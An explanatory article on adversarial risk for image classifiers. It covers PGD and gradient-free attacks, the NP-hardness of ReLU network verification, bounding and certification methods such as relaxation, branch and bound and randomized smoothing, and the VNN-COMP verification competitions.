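# Gradient-free adversarial attacks and surrogate losses for adversarial risk

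## Adversarial risk and the basic terms

Adversarial risk measures how badly a machine-learning classifier performs when an attacker makes the most harmful small change to each input. Researchers use it to judge whether a classifier would withstand a deliberate attacker and to look for rare failures that ordinary testing misses. They can't compute it exactly for most neural networks, so they estimate it by attacking the network and counting how often the attack succeeds. The estimate therefore depends on the attack. Gradient-free attacks run the model and use only its outputs. Surrogate losses are smooth quantities that an attack or a training procedure can optimise in place of the yes-or-no measure of whether the classifier is wrong.

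A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and assigns it to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural network does this by computing one number per class, called a logit, and predicting the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order. The simplest way to grade a prediction is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one. Its average over many inputs is the error rate.

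An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within an allowed set of changes, so that the classifier gets it wrong. The best-known one comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda, which the image network GoogLeNet classified correctly, and shifted every pixel value up or down by 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image can store on GoogLeNet's internal scale. The network then classified the picture as a gibbon, with high confidence. The widely reprinted figure shows the changes as a square of coloured noise, but that square is amplified for display, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*.

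Adversarial attacks are older than deep learning. In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces them to work from 1988 and to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two groups independently found that gradient optimisation efficiently produces adversarial inputs for both linear models and neural networks.

### Three kinds of risk

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, set out three quantities that are easy to confuse. Write $m_\theta$ for a model with parameters $\theta$, $\ell$ for the loss, and $D$ for the distribution from which inputs $x$ and their labels $y$ come. The expected risk is the ordinary average loss:

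$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\ell(m_\theta(x),y)$$

A test set estimates this well, but it says little about rare disasters. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the arithmetic: if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of turning up a single failure. Someone who cannot afford even one failure would rather know the worst-case risk, the largest loss on any input that can occur at all:

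$$\sup_{(x,y)\in \mathrm{supp}(D)}\;\ell(m_\theta(x),y)$$

Here "sup", the supremum, is the largest value (or the limit of the largest values), and $\mathrm{supp}(D)$, the support, is the set of all input-label pairs that the distribution can produce. Adversarial risk sits between the two. It averages over inputs, as expected risk does, but takes the worst case in a small neighbourhood $N_\epsilon(x)$ of each one, its perturbation set:

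$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sup_{x'\in N_\epsilon(x)}\ell(m_\theta(x'),y)\Big]$$

With the 0-1 loss, adversarial risk is the share of inputs that have at least one misclassified point in their perturbation set. Each set includes the unaltered input, so adversarial risk is never lower than the ordinary error rate.

Uesato and colleagues give two reasons for using the local version of the risk rather than the global one. First, a naive search of the whole input space could require exponentially more computation as the number of input dimensions grows, whereas a search within distance $\epsilon$ of a known point is a bounded problem that standard optimisers can at least attempt. Second, a global search requires knowledge of which inputs can occur and what their correct labels are, but the classifier is supposed to learn those labels. Near a labelled test image, this difficulty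 goes away if $\epsilon$ is small enough that the true label stays the same throughout the neighbourhood. A third reason follows from the formulas. Under the 0-1 loss, the worst-case risk is 1 if the classifier makes even one mistake anywhere, so it cannot be used to rank two imperfect classifiers.

A low value of the local version, however, is evidence of robustness only in the neighbourhoods of the inputs tested. Uesato and colleagues also call adversarial risk a lower bound on worst-case risk, which holds because they admit into $N_\epsilon(x)$ only points that the data distribution could produce. Most later work allows every point within the distance limit, including images that the distribution could not produce, so the bound is no longer guaranteed.

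### Norms and epsilon

Specifying which changes are allowed requires a measure of their size. The $L_\infty$ norm of a change is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate, and the $L_2$ norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The most common limit for small colour images is $L_\infty$ with $\epsilon = 8/255$. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software usually divides by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. An $\epsilon$ of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to 8 on the original scale, so a value of 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. The attacker may change all the values at once. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, has 3,072 values.

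An $L_2$ limit applies to the combined change across all colour values. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, a common choice on the same images, the attacker can move one colour value by about 127 steps and leave the rest unchanged, or move all 3,072 by about 2.3 steps each. Epsilons in different norms are therefore not comparable. Epsilons on different scales are not directly comparable either. Uesato and colleagues write $\epsilon = 8$ for what other papers write as 8/255 or 0.031.

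The assumption that the label stays constant needs checking when $\epsilon$ is large. Carlini and colleagues note that at an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. A distance of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, while people can often still read MNIST's handwritten digits at 0.3.

Norm limits also describe real attackers poorly. NIST recounts a study in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without running an optimiser. Carlini and colleagues accept that the norm-bounded setting is "highly limited", but defend it because it is precise enough to study and because a classifier that fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under realistic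 ones too. However, a classifier with low adversarial risk at 8/255 may still fail on cropped images.

### A linear classifier, worked by hand

The worst change has a simple formula for a two-class linear classifier. With weights $w$ and bias $b$, the classifier computes the score $w\cdot x + b$ and predicts $+1$ or $-1$ according to its sign. If the true label is $y$, the margin is $y(w\cdot x+b)$, which is positive when the classifier is right.

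Now let the attacker add a change $\delta$ with every $|\delta_i| \le \epsilon$. The margin moves by the sum of the terms $y w_i \delta_i$, and the attacker can treat each coordinate separately. The most that coordinate $i$ can take off is $\epsilon|w_i|$, which happens at $\delta_i = -\epsilon\, y\, \mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. Adding up gives

$$\text{worst margin} = y(w\cdot x+b) - \epsilon\,\|w\|_1,$$

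where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. (Goodfellow and colleagues print a training loss based on this result in which the label also multiplies the penalty term. That is right only for $y=+1$.)

A linear classifier with weights $w=(1,-2)$ and no bias gives the point $x=(1,0)$, labelled $+1$, a score of 1. If each coordinate can change by at most $\epsilon$, the worst score is $1-\epsilon\|w\|_1 = 1-3\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=0.2$ this is $0.4$, so no allowed change causes a misclassification. At $\epsilon=0.4$ it is $-0.2$, reached at the point $(0.6, 0.4)$, and the classifier fails. The worst score reaches zero at $\epsilon=1/3$. Under an $L_2$ limit, the penalty uses the Euclidean length of $w$ instead, about 2.24, so at $\epsilon=0.4$ the worst score is about 0.11 and the classification is still correct.

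A random change drawn uniformly from the $L_\infty$ box at $\epsilon=0.4$ makes the same classifier err only one time in 64. The gap between random and worst-case changes is much larger in high dimensions, because the worst-case shift grows with the number of coordinates while random contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on digits adversarially perturbed at $\epsilon=0.25$. For a model like this, one can compute the adversarial risk on a test set by counting the images whose clean margin is smaller than $\epsilon\|w\|_1$.

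### Projected gradient descent

A deep network generally has no such formula, and enumeration is infeasible because the $L_\infty$ box of 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image can hold up to $17^{3072}$ storable images. The network does have a gradient, which is the list of slopes measuring how the loss responds to a tiny change in each input value.

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues treats the network as if it were linear and takes one step of size $\epsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's signs. This attack is optimal on a linear classifier but only a rough guess on anything else, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes it as designed to be fast, not to find the best perturbation. Later attacks take many small steps, and the standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD). *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial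 Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure roughly as follows.

1. Pick a random starting point in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of a smooth attack loss with respect to the input. (The 0-1 loss is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is no use.)
3. Take a small step of size $\alpha$ that increases the loss, often along the signs of the gradient.
4. Project: if the point has left the perturbation set, move it to the nearest point inside. For an $L_\infty$ limit this just means clipping each value to within $\epsilon$ of the original.
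5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then restart from a new random point. Stop as soon as the classifier makes a mistake.

With the sign rule, one iteration reads

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{N_\epsilon(x)}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(m_\theta(x^t),y))\big),$$

where $\Pi$ is the projection and $\ell$ is now the smooth loss. On the linear example with $\epsilon = 0.4$ and $\alpha=0.1$, starting from $x$ itself, PGD reaches the worst point $(0.6, 0.4)$ in four steps. A fifth step would leave the box, and clipping puts the point back.

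To test PGD on real networks, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different points but at very similar loss values, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they conceded that such attacks might miss rare points with much higher loss. The conjecture has held up reasonably well for the networks they trained. They reported 46% accuracy under attack for their CIFAR-10 network, and two years later Gowal and colleagues lowered it to 44.03% with a modified PGD. The conjecture is unreliable for networks whose gradients are misleading. On any network, PGD can only underestimate adversarial risk, because the adversarial examples it finds are real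 but it may miss others.

### What the attacker can see

PGD needs gradients, so the attacker must have access to the model's internals. Researchers classify attackers as "white-box" if they know everything about the model, "black-box" if they know little or nothing beyond its outputs, and "grey-box" if they know something in between. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) notes that authors often use these terms with more than one meaning. It is clearer to state what the model returns to the attacker.

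An attacker with gradients knows at once which way to change every coordinate. A score-based attacker sees only logits or probabilities, and has to find the direction by trying inputs and comparing their scores. In the linear example, raising the second coordinate from 0 to 0.01 lowers the score from 1 to 0.98, so the attacker learns that raising this coordinate lowers the score. A label-only attacker making the same change sees "+1" both before and after, because the label changes only when the point crosses the decision boundary. Each query therefore gives this attacker far less information.

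Some attackers build their adversarial examples on a substitute model instead of searching on the target, hoping that the examples transfer. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to do this against a remote service that returns only labels. They began with a very small set of inputs, such as ten images of each digit, and had the service label them. They trained their own network on these labels, used its gradients to generate new inputs in the directions where its output changed most, had the service label those too, and repeated the process. Then they attacked their own network with ordinary gradient methods and sent the resulting examples to the service. A network hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of them. With simpler substitutes, the rates were 96.19% for a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% for one hosted by Google,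 and *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that those two attacks used 800 queries. NIST describes the queries as score-based, but Papernot and colleagues used only labels. All of these targets were undefended models from a decade ago. The method depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target, so a transferred attack may fail because the target is robust or just because the substitute is bad.

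An evaluator usually has the full model and should use it. NIST explains that studying attackers with full knowledge tests the system against the worst case. Carlini and colleagues add that robustness to such attackers implies robustness to weaker ones, but the reverse does not hold. Gradient-free attacks may therefore seem an odd choice, since they ignore gradients that the evaluator could use.

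The reason to do so is gradient masking, where a model has adversarial examples but its gradients are useless for finding them. Suppose the linear classifier above first rounds each coordinate to the nearest tenth. Its score is then constant near $x$, so the gradient there is exactly zero. PGD started at $x$ never moves and finds no adversarial example at $\epsilon=0.4$, even though $(0.6,0.4)$ still gets the score $-0.2$. An attacker can recover the hidden slope by comparing scores at points a finite distance apart. The inputs $(1,0.1)$ and $(1,-0.1)$ score 0.8 and 1.2, which gives a slope of $-2$ in the second coordinate.

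Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend gradient-free attacks mainly as a diagnostic. An attack that ignores gradients should do worse than one that uses them on nearly every input. If it does better, that is strong evidence of gradient masking, and the PGD result overstates the model's robustness. The check can also fail. A defence that thresholds its output scores deprives a score-based attack of useful information, much as gradient masking does to a gradient-based attack, and the gradient-free attacks of 2019 had particular difficulty with randomised models.

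Gradient-free attacks are also slower. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) described the gradient-based attacks of the time as fast but brittle, and score-based and label-only attacks as fairly reliable but slow. According to Carlini and colleagues, gradient attacks under an $L_\infty$ bound of 8/255 generally converged within 100 iterations on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, while attacks without gradients could take more than 100,000 queries. In 2025, NIST reported that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier.

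## Why adversarial risk cannot be computed exactly, and how it is bounded from above

Computing adversarial risk requires solving a separate maximisation problem for every test image. A linear classifier has a formula for the maximum, but a deep network's loss is not concave in the input and can have many local peaks. Reaching one peak does not show whether a higher one exists elsewhere in the set of allowed inputs. Checking every point is also infeasible, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions.

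### How a ReLU network divides its inputs

Most of the theory concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU takes a weighted sum $z$ of the previous layer's values and outputs $\max(0,z)$. It is "on" when $z$ is positive and "off" otherwise. If we fix which units are on, the whole network reduces to a single linear function, because each unit either passes $z$ through unchanged or outputs zero. The input space therefore splits into pieces on which the network is linear, one for each on-off pattern that some input produces. Under an $L_\infty$ limit, finding the lowest margin within one piece is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly, but the number of pieces makes the full problem difficult.

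Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, sort the units for a given perturbation set into those that are on for every allowed input, those that are off for every allowed input, and the rest, which are undecided. Only the undecided units create new linear pieces, but $n$ of them can create up to $2^n$ patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, observed this growth in solvers that enumerate the cases. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks they wanted to verify have 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to $2^{300} \approx 2\times10^{90}$ patterns.

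$2^n$ is an upper limit on the number of on-off patterns, and it is far too high for networks with few inputs, since no input produces most of the patterns. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, found the exact maximum of networks with three inputs and 32 ReLUs in one hidden layer. The maximum must lie at a corner where three planes meet (the planes on which a unit switches, plus the six faces of the input box), so he checked all 8,436 triples of planes instead of the over four billion on-off patterns of the 32 units. But the number of candidate corners grows very quickly with the number of inputs, which makes this method infeasible for an image.

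### The reduction from 3-SAT

Katz and colleagues showed that no method can efficiently avoid the enumeration on every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. Deciding whether a box of inputs contains an adversarial example is a problem of this type.

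NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is the adversarial example itself, since anyone can run the network on it. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. A fast algorithm for any one of them would give fast algorithms for all, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. ("Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.)

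The proof starts from 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each with three terms, such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of the variables makes every clause true. Katz and colleagues turn any such formula into a network in three steps.

1. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A negated variable becomes $1-x$.
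2. Each clause with terms $q_1,q_2,q_3$ becomes one ReLU, which computes $y=1-\max(0,\,1-q_1-q_2-q_3)$. If at least one term is 1, $y$ is exactly 1. If all three are 0, $y$ is 0.
3. The output adds up the $y$ values. With $m$ clauses, it reaches $m$ only if every clause is true.

For the clause above, the input $(0,0,1)$ gives terms $0,0,0$, so $y=0$, while $(1,1,0)$ gives $1,1,1$, so $y=1$. A fast algorithm for deciding whether the output can reach $m$ could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

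One gap remains, because a perturbation set also contains fractional inputs. If every variable is set to 1/2, the terms of every clause add up to 3/2 and every formula looks satisfiable. Katz and colleagues add a small circuit to exclude such points, but the expression they print, $\max(0,\epsilon-x)+\max(0,x-1+\epsilon)$, which they require to lie between 0 and $\epsilon$, equals 0 at $x=1/2$ and so does not exclude that point. Requiring $\max(0,x)-\max(0,2x-1)$ to be 0 instead excludes all fractional values, because on the interval from 0 to 1 this expression equals the smaller of $x$ and $1-x$, which is 0 only at $x=0$ and $x=1$.

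Soltanalian's construction needs no such constraint. For a formula with $k$ variables and $m$ clauses, it uses four ReLUs per clause and a single output score. The maximum score over the box $[0,1]^k$ is exactly $(m-u)/3$, where $u$ is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. This box is an $L_\infty$ perturbation set of radius 1/2 around its centre. If a classifier switches class when the score crosses a suitable threshold, deciding whether an attacker can make it switch is equivalent to deciding whether the formula is satisfiable.

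Making the network narrow doesn't help either. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove that the problem stays NP-complete for ReLU networks with at most four units in any hidden layer. They also treat networks with smooth units, such as tanh or GELU, for which verification with a small tolerance on the output is still NP-complete at six units per layer.

### Approximate answers and noisy weights

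Approximating the distance to the nearest adversarial example can also be hard. Let $r_0$ be the size of the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and let $r$ be a smaller distance within which an algorithm guarantees that no adversarial example exists. The ratio $r_0/r$ measures how much robustness the guarantee misses. Weng and colleagues proved that, for changes measured in the $L_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute changes), no polynomial-time algorithm can keep this ratio below about $\ln n$ on every ReLU network with $n$ neurons, unless P = NP. They reduced from set cover, the problem of covering a collection of items with as few of the given sets as possible, for which the same limit was already known. For 10,000 neurons, $\ln n$ is about 9.2, but the theorem describes how the limit grows in large networks and does not give a precise value for any particular network. It also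 covers only $L_1$, whereas most image benchmarks use $L_\infty$ or $L_2$.

Another hope was that the hard networks are atypical. The networks in these proofs depend on exact weights, such as 1 and −1/2, and a little random noise might break the construction. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programs can be very slow on specially built problems but is fast on average once noise is added to them.

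Soltanalian's technical report of July 2026 rules out the general version of this hope for exact verification. He adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $2^{-11}$, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias of a network whose original weights are at most 1 in size. He shows that no verifier that is always correct can have polynomial expected running time on the noisy versions of every network, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm. His argument uses a stronger hardness result for 3-SAT, that it is hard to tell formulas whose $m$ clauses can all be true together from formulas in which at most nine tenths can. The network's maximum score is $m/3$ in the first case and at most $0.3m$ in the second, so the gap grows in proportion to $m$. The combined effect of the noise also grows in proportion to $m$, but at this noise level it stays smaller than the gap,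 and the probability that it changes the right answer is at most $e^{-m/8}$.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open

These theorems describe the hardest networks in a family as network size grows. They don't show that any particular trained network is hard, and Soltanalian states that he does not claim typical trained networks usually are. Even when the problem is hard, PGD may well find the worst point in the perturbation set, but the evaluator would then lack a proof that no other point is worse.

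Katz and colleagues' experiments show that practice can differ greatly from the worst case. Their solver, Reluplex, postpones the on-off choices and splits on a unit only when it has to. On the collision-avoidance networks, which have only five inputs, it never needed nested splits anywhere near 300 deep. For one input, it took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 altered the network's advice, but just over four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1. For another, it proved robustness at 0.025 and found an adversarial example at 0.05, so the smallest harmful change lies between those two values.

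How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it is written. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) include problems made with ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function, but units that were always on or always off become undecided. Both networks have the same adversarial risk, but the second takes more work to verify. A verifier's failure on a network is therefore weak evidence that the network is fragile.

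### Interval bounds

Exact answers can take too much computation, so verifiers usually compute a lower bound on the classifier's margin over the whole perturbation set. If the bound is positive, the set contains no adversarial example and the verifier certifies the image. If it is negative, the image may or may not be robust.

The method that needs the least computation tracks an interval for every unit. Suppose a layer's inputs have midpoints $c$ and half-widths $r$. After multiplication by weights $W$ and addition of biases $b$, the outputs have midpoints $Wc+b$ and half-widths $|W|r$, where $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. For a single linear score whose inputs have half-width $\epsilon$, the output half-width is the same $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ that gives the exact worst case of a linear classifier. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of an interval with zero. Repeating this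 through every layer takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

The price is that the method forgets how the units depend on each other. Take the tiny network

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),\qquad x\in[-1,1].$$

The sum of the two ReLUs has a maximum of 1. Each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so the interval method adds the upper ends and gets a bound of 2. But the ReLUs can't both be 1, because one equals 1 only at $x=1$ and the other only at $x=-1$. Splitting the problem on the sign of $x$ accounts for this. For $x\ge0$, the second ReLU is 0 and the first is at most 1, so the bound is 1. For $x\le0$, the roles are swapped and the bound is again 1. The overall bound is the larger of the two, which equals the exact maximum.

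In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer. Unless training has kept the intervals narrow, the final interval is often too wide to certify anything.

### Linear relaxation

A better bound keeps each unit as a function of the input for as long as possible. If the sum $z$ entering an undecided ReLU lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, Weng and colleagues enclose the ReLU between two parallel lines:

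$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l).$$

Units that are always on or always off are already linear, so they need no approximation. The verifier substitutes these lines backwards through the layers to get an upper and a lower bound on each output that are linear in the original input. It can then find the worst case of each bound as it would for a linear classifier.

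For $|x|$ on $[-1,1]$, both units have $l=-1$ and $u=1$. The upper lines are $(x+1)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$, which add up to 1, so the relaxation gives the true maximum without splitting anything.

Weng and colleagues compared their bounds with the exact answers from Reluplex on small networks. The true smallest harmful change was two to three times what they could certify, and their method was more than 10,000 times faster. Their theorem shows that no such method can be this close on every network, at least in $L_1$. The method handled image networks of up to seven layers and more than 10,000 neurons in tens of seconds on one processor core.

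Later methods choose the slope of the lower line to suit the problem, since any line $az$ with $a$ between 0 and 1 lies below the ReLU. For example, on the interval from −1 to 2, the parallel lines above give $|x|$ a lower bound of $-1/3$, while slopes of zero give its true minimum, 0. The α-CROWN method uses gradient ascent to find the slopes that give the tightest final bound.

### Branch and bound

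Relaxation alone still fails on many images, so the strongest verifiers combine it with splitting.

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set. If it is positive, the image is certified.
2. Otherwise choose an undecided unit and make two subproblems, one in which the unit is on and one in which it is off. (For networks with few inputs, it can be better to cut the input box in two.)
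3. Bound each subproblem again, and drop those with a positive bound.
4. Go on splitting the rest until none remain, or a real adversarial example turns up, or time runs out.

A slightly larger example needs both parts. Let three inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ each lie between 0 and 1, and let the score be $|a-b|+|b-c|+|a-c|$, which takes six ReLUs. The maximum is 2, since the sum is always twice the distance between the largest and smallest inputs. Interval bounds give 6, and the linear relaxation gives 3, or 1 for each absolute value.

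The search next splits on whether $a\ge b$. If $a\ge b$, the first term is $a-b$, but the total bound is still 3. A second split is on whether $b\ge c$. If $b\ge c$, the first two terms add up to $a-c$, the third is at most 1, and the bound drops to 2. If instead $b\le c$, one more split, on whether $a\ge c$, also lowers the bound to 2. The half of the problem with $a\le b$ works the same way. The search ends after six cases, although six ReLUs have 64 on-off patterns.

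Branch and bound saves work in this way when a good bound lets it drop a case early, but that isn't always possible. Soltanalian points out that when a sum of this form has one term for each link in a graph, its maximum equals the graph's "max cut", the largest number of links that can run between two groups of nodes. Finding that number is also NP-hard.

Branch and bound settles every case for a ReLU network if it runs long enough, and verifiers with this property are called "complete". In practice, evaluators set a time limit, so some images remain undecided.

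### Randomized smoothing

Unlike the methods so far, which need the network's weights, randomized smoothing needs only the labels that a classifier returns, so it works for networks of any size and design. However, it certifies a smoothed version of the base classifier, not the base classifier itself. We add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate of the input, record the base classifier's label, and repeat many times. The smoothed classifier outputs the label that the base classifier gives most often.

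If the base classifier gives label A with probability $p>1/2$ under the noise, then the smoothed classifier outputs A for every input within the $L_2$ distance

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. To see why, consider the least favourable base classifier that still has this $p$. Its boundary is a flat plane with a share $p$ of the noise on the A side. Moving the input a distance $r$ straight towards the plane lowers the share to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$, and this stays above one half as long as $r<R$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, the certified radius is about 0.64.

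Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so the evaluator estimates it from a sample and puts a lower confidence limit into the formula. This makes the guarantee statistical. At 99.9% confidence per image, up to 10 of 10,000 certificates could be wrong on average. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the lower limit on $p$ at this confidence is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about $3.8\sigma$. Raising $\sigma$ increases this maximum radius but makes the noisy images harder to classify.

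The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so someone who deploys the base classifier instead has no guarantee. An attacker may still find adversarial examples for the base classifier very close to the original image.

Gaussian smoothing works well for the $L_2$ norm but poorly for $L_\infty$. The corners of the $L_\infty$ box of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image are at an $L_2$ distance of $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255$, or about 1.74, from the image. Certifying the whole box with $\sigma=0.5$ would require the base classifier to give the same label to 99.975% of noisy copies, even though the noise typically moves each colour value by more than 100 of its 255 steps (before any clipping).

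The method's advantage is that it scales to large classifiers. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists a smoothed and adversarially trained ImageNet classifier from 2020 with certified accuracy of 45.0% at radius 1.0 and 28.0% at radius 2.0. Branch and bound is far from being able to certify full-size ImageNet classifiers against changes of that size.

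### Bracketing the true error

An attack and a verifier bound the same number from opposite sides. Under the 0-1 loss, for one classifier, one perturbation set and one fixed set of test images,

$$\text{error found by attack}\;\le\;\text{true adversarial error}\;\le\;\text{error not certified}.$$

The last quantity is the share of images that the verifier could not prove both correct and robust. Suppose a classifier gets 150 of 1,000 test images wrong with no attack, an attack breaks another 300, and a verifier certifies 400. The remaining 150 images are undecided, so the true adversarial error is between 45% and 60%. A better attack can raise the lower bound, and a better verifier can reduce the upper bound. The part of the error that the attack misses, called obscurity, is at most 15 percentage points here.

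These bounds hold only for those 1,000 images. An estimate for new images from the same source also has sampling error. Both bounds must refer to the same model. If the certificate comes from randomized smoothing, the attack therefore has to target the smoothed classifier, and the upper bound holds only with the stated confidence.

Without a verifier, the upper bound on adversarial risk is 100%. An attack gives only a lower bound, however long it runs. One example is the attack by Gowal and colleagues on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues.

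### The verification competitions

Developers compare their verifiers every year in VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Each problem consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs, a property to check and a time limit. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing for an undecided case, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

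*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the latest round, which ended in July 2026. Its main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, as in 2025, was α,β-CROWN, which combines optimised linear relaxation on graphics processors with branch and bound, and adds extra inequalities ("cutting planes") that exclude impossible combinations of units. Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that runs PGD and then tries linear relaxation without splitting, finished ninth of thirteen.

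SobolBox, which came twelfth, treats the network as a black box. It spreads sample points over the allowed inputs, refines the most promising ones and looks for violations. If it finds none, and the range of outputs it has seen contains no violation, it can report that the property holds. Its developer describes such answers as high-confidence but unsound. Like any failed attack, they rest on the outputs the search reached, so they can't provide an upper bound on adversarial risk.

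The organisers and participants choose the competition's problems to separate good verifiers from better ones, so the share of problems solved is not a certified accuracy. For the benchmark based on small vision transformers, which uses CIFAR-10 images at $\epsilon=1/255$, the proposers removed the images for which PGD found an adversarial example in 1,000 restarts and those that a simple relaxation could certify. The remaining images make up the gap between the attack's lower bound on adversarial risk and the relaxation's upper bound. The CIFAR-100 benchmark also leaves out images that are easy to certify, but keeps some with known adversarial examples (about 18% of the problems) to catch faulty verifiers.

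Network size still limits verification. The largest classifier in the 2026 main track, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters and takes ImageNet pictures. It is used in just 18 problems, which have a total time budget of six hours, and some of them allow changes to only one pixel. The CIFAR-100 networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and verifiers get 100 seconds per image.

Certificates can also be wrong because verifiers have bugs. One benchmark tests for this by turning 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas into ReLU networks, much as in the NP-completeness proof, so the right answers are known in advance. Another plants counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find, so a verifier that returns "robust" on those instances has almost certainly made a mistake.

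Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but a deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, and its output can depend slightly on the software and the order of operations. Earlier rounds of the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance, so one program could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would be counted as correct. Since 2026 the input has to satisfy the constraints exactly. If the output meets them only to within $10^{-4}$, the program still earns its points, but the organisers don't use the result to penalise another program's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that results very close to the boundary may still change with the details of the computation.

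### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right and a verifier proves robust. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses it as the main measure and notes that it can never exceed the same network's accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses the same relation to judge a verifier that needs little compute. The paper certifies CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 with linear relaxation alone and reports accuracy under attack as the upper limit on what a complete verifier could certify. If the two figures are close, there is little reason to spend compute on branch and bound.

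Methods based on Lipschitz constants have the best certified results at 8/255. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls them the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" there and excludes this setting from its comparison of training methods for ReLU networks. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. If no logit can change by more than $K$ times the $L_\infty$ size of the perturbation, the margin can fall by at most $2K\epsilon$, and any image with a larger margin is certified after one run of the network. With $K=1$ and $\epsilon=8/255$, the margin has to exceed about 0.063.

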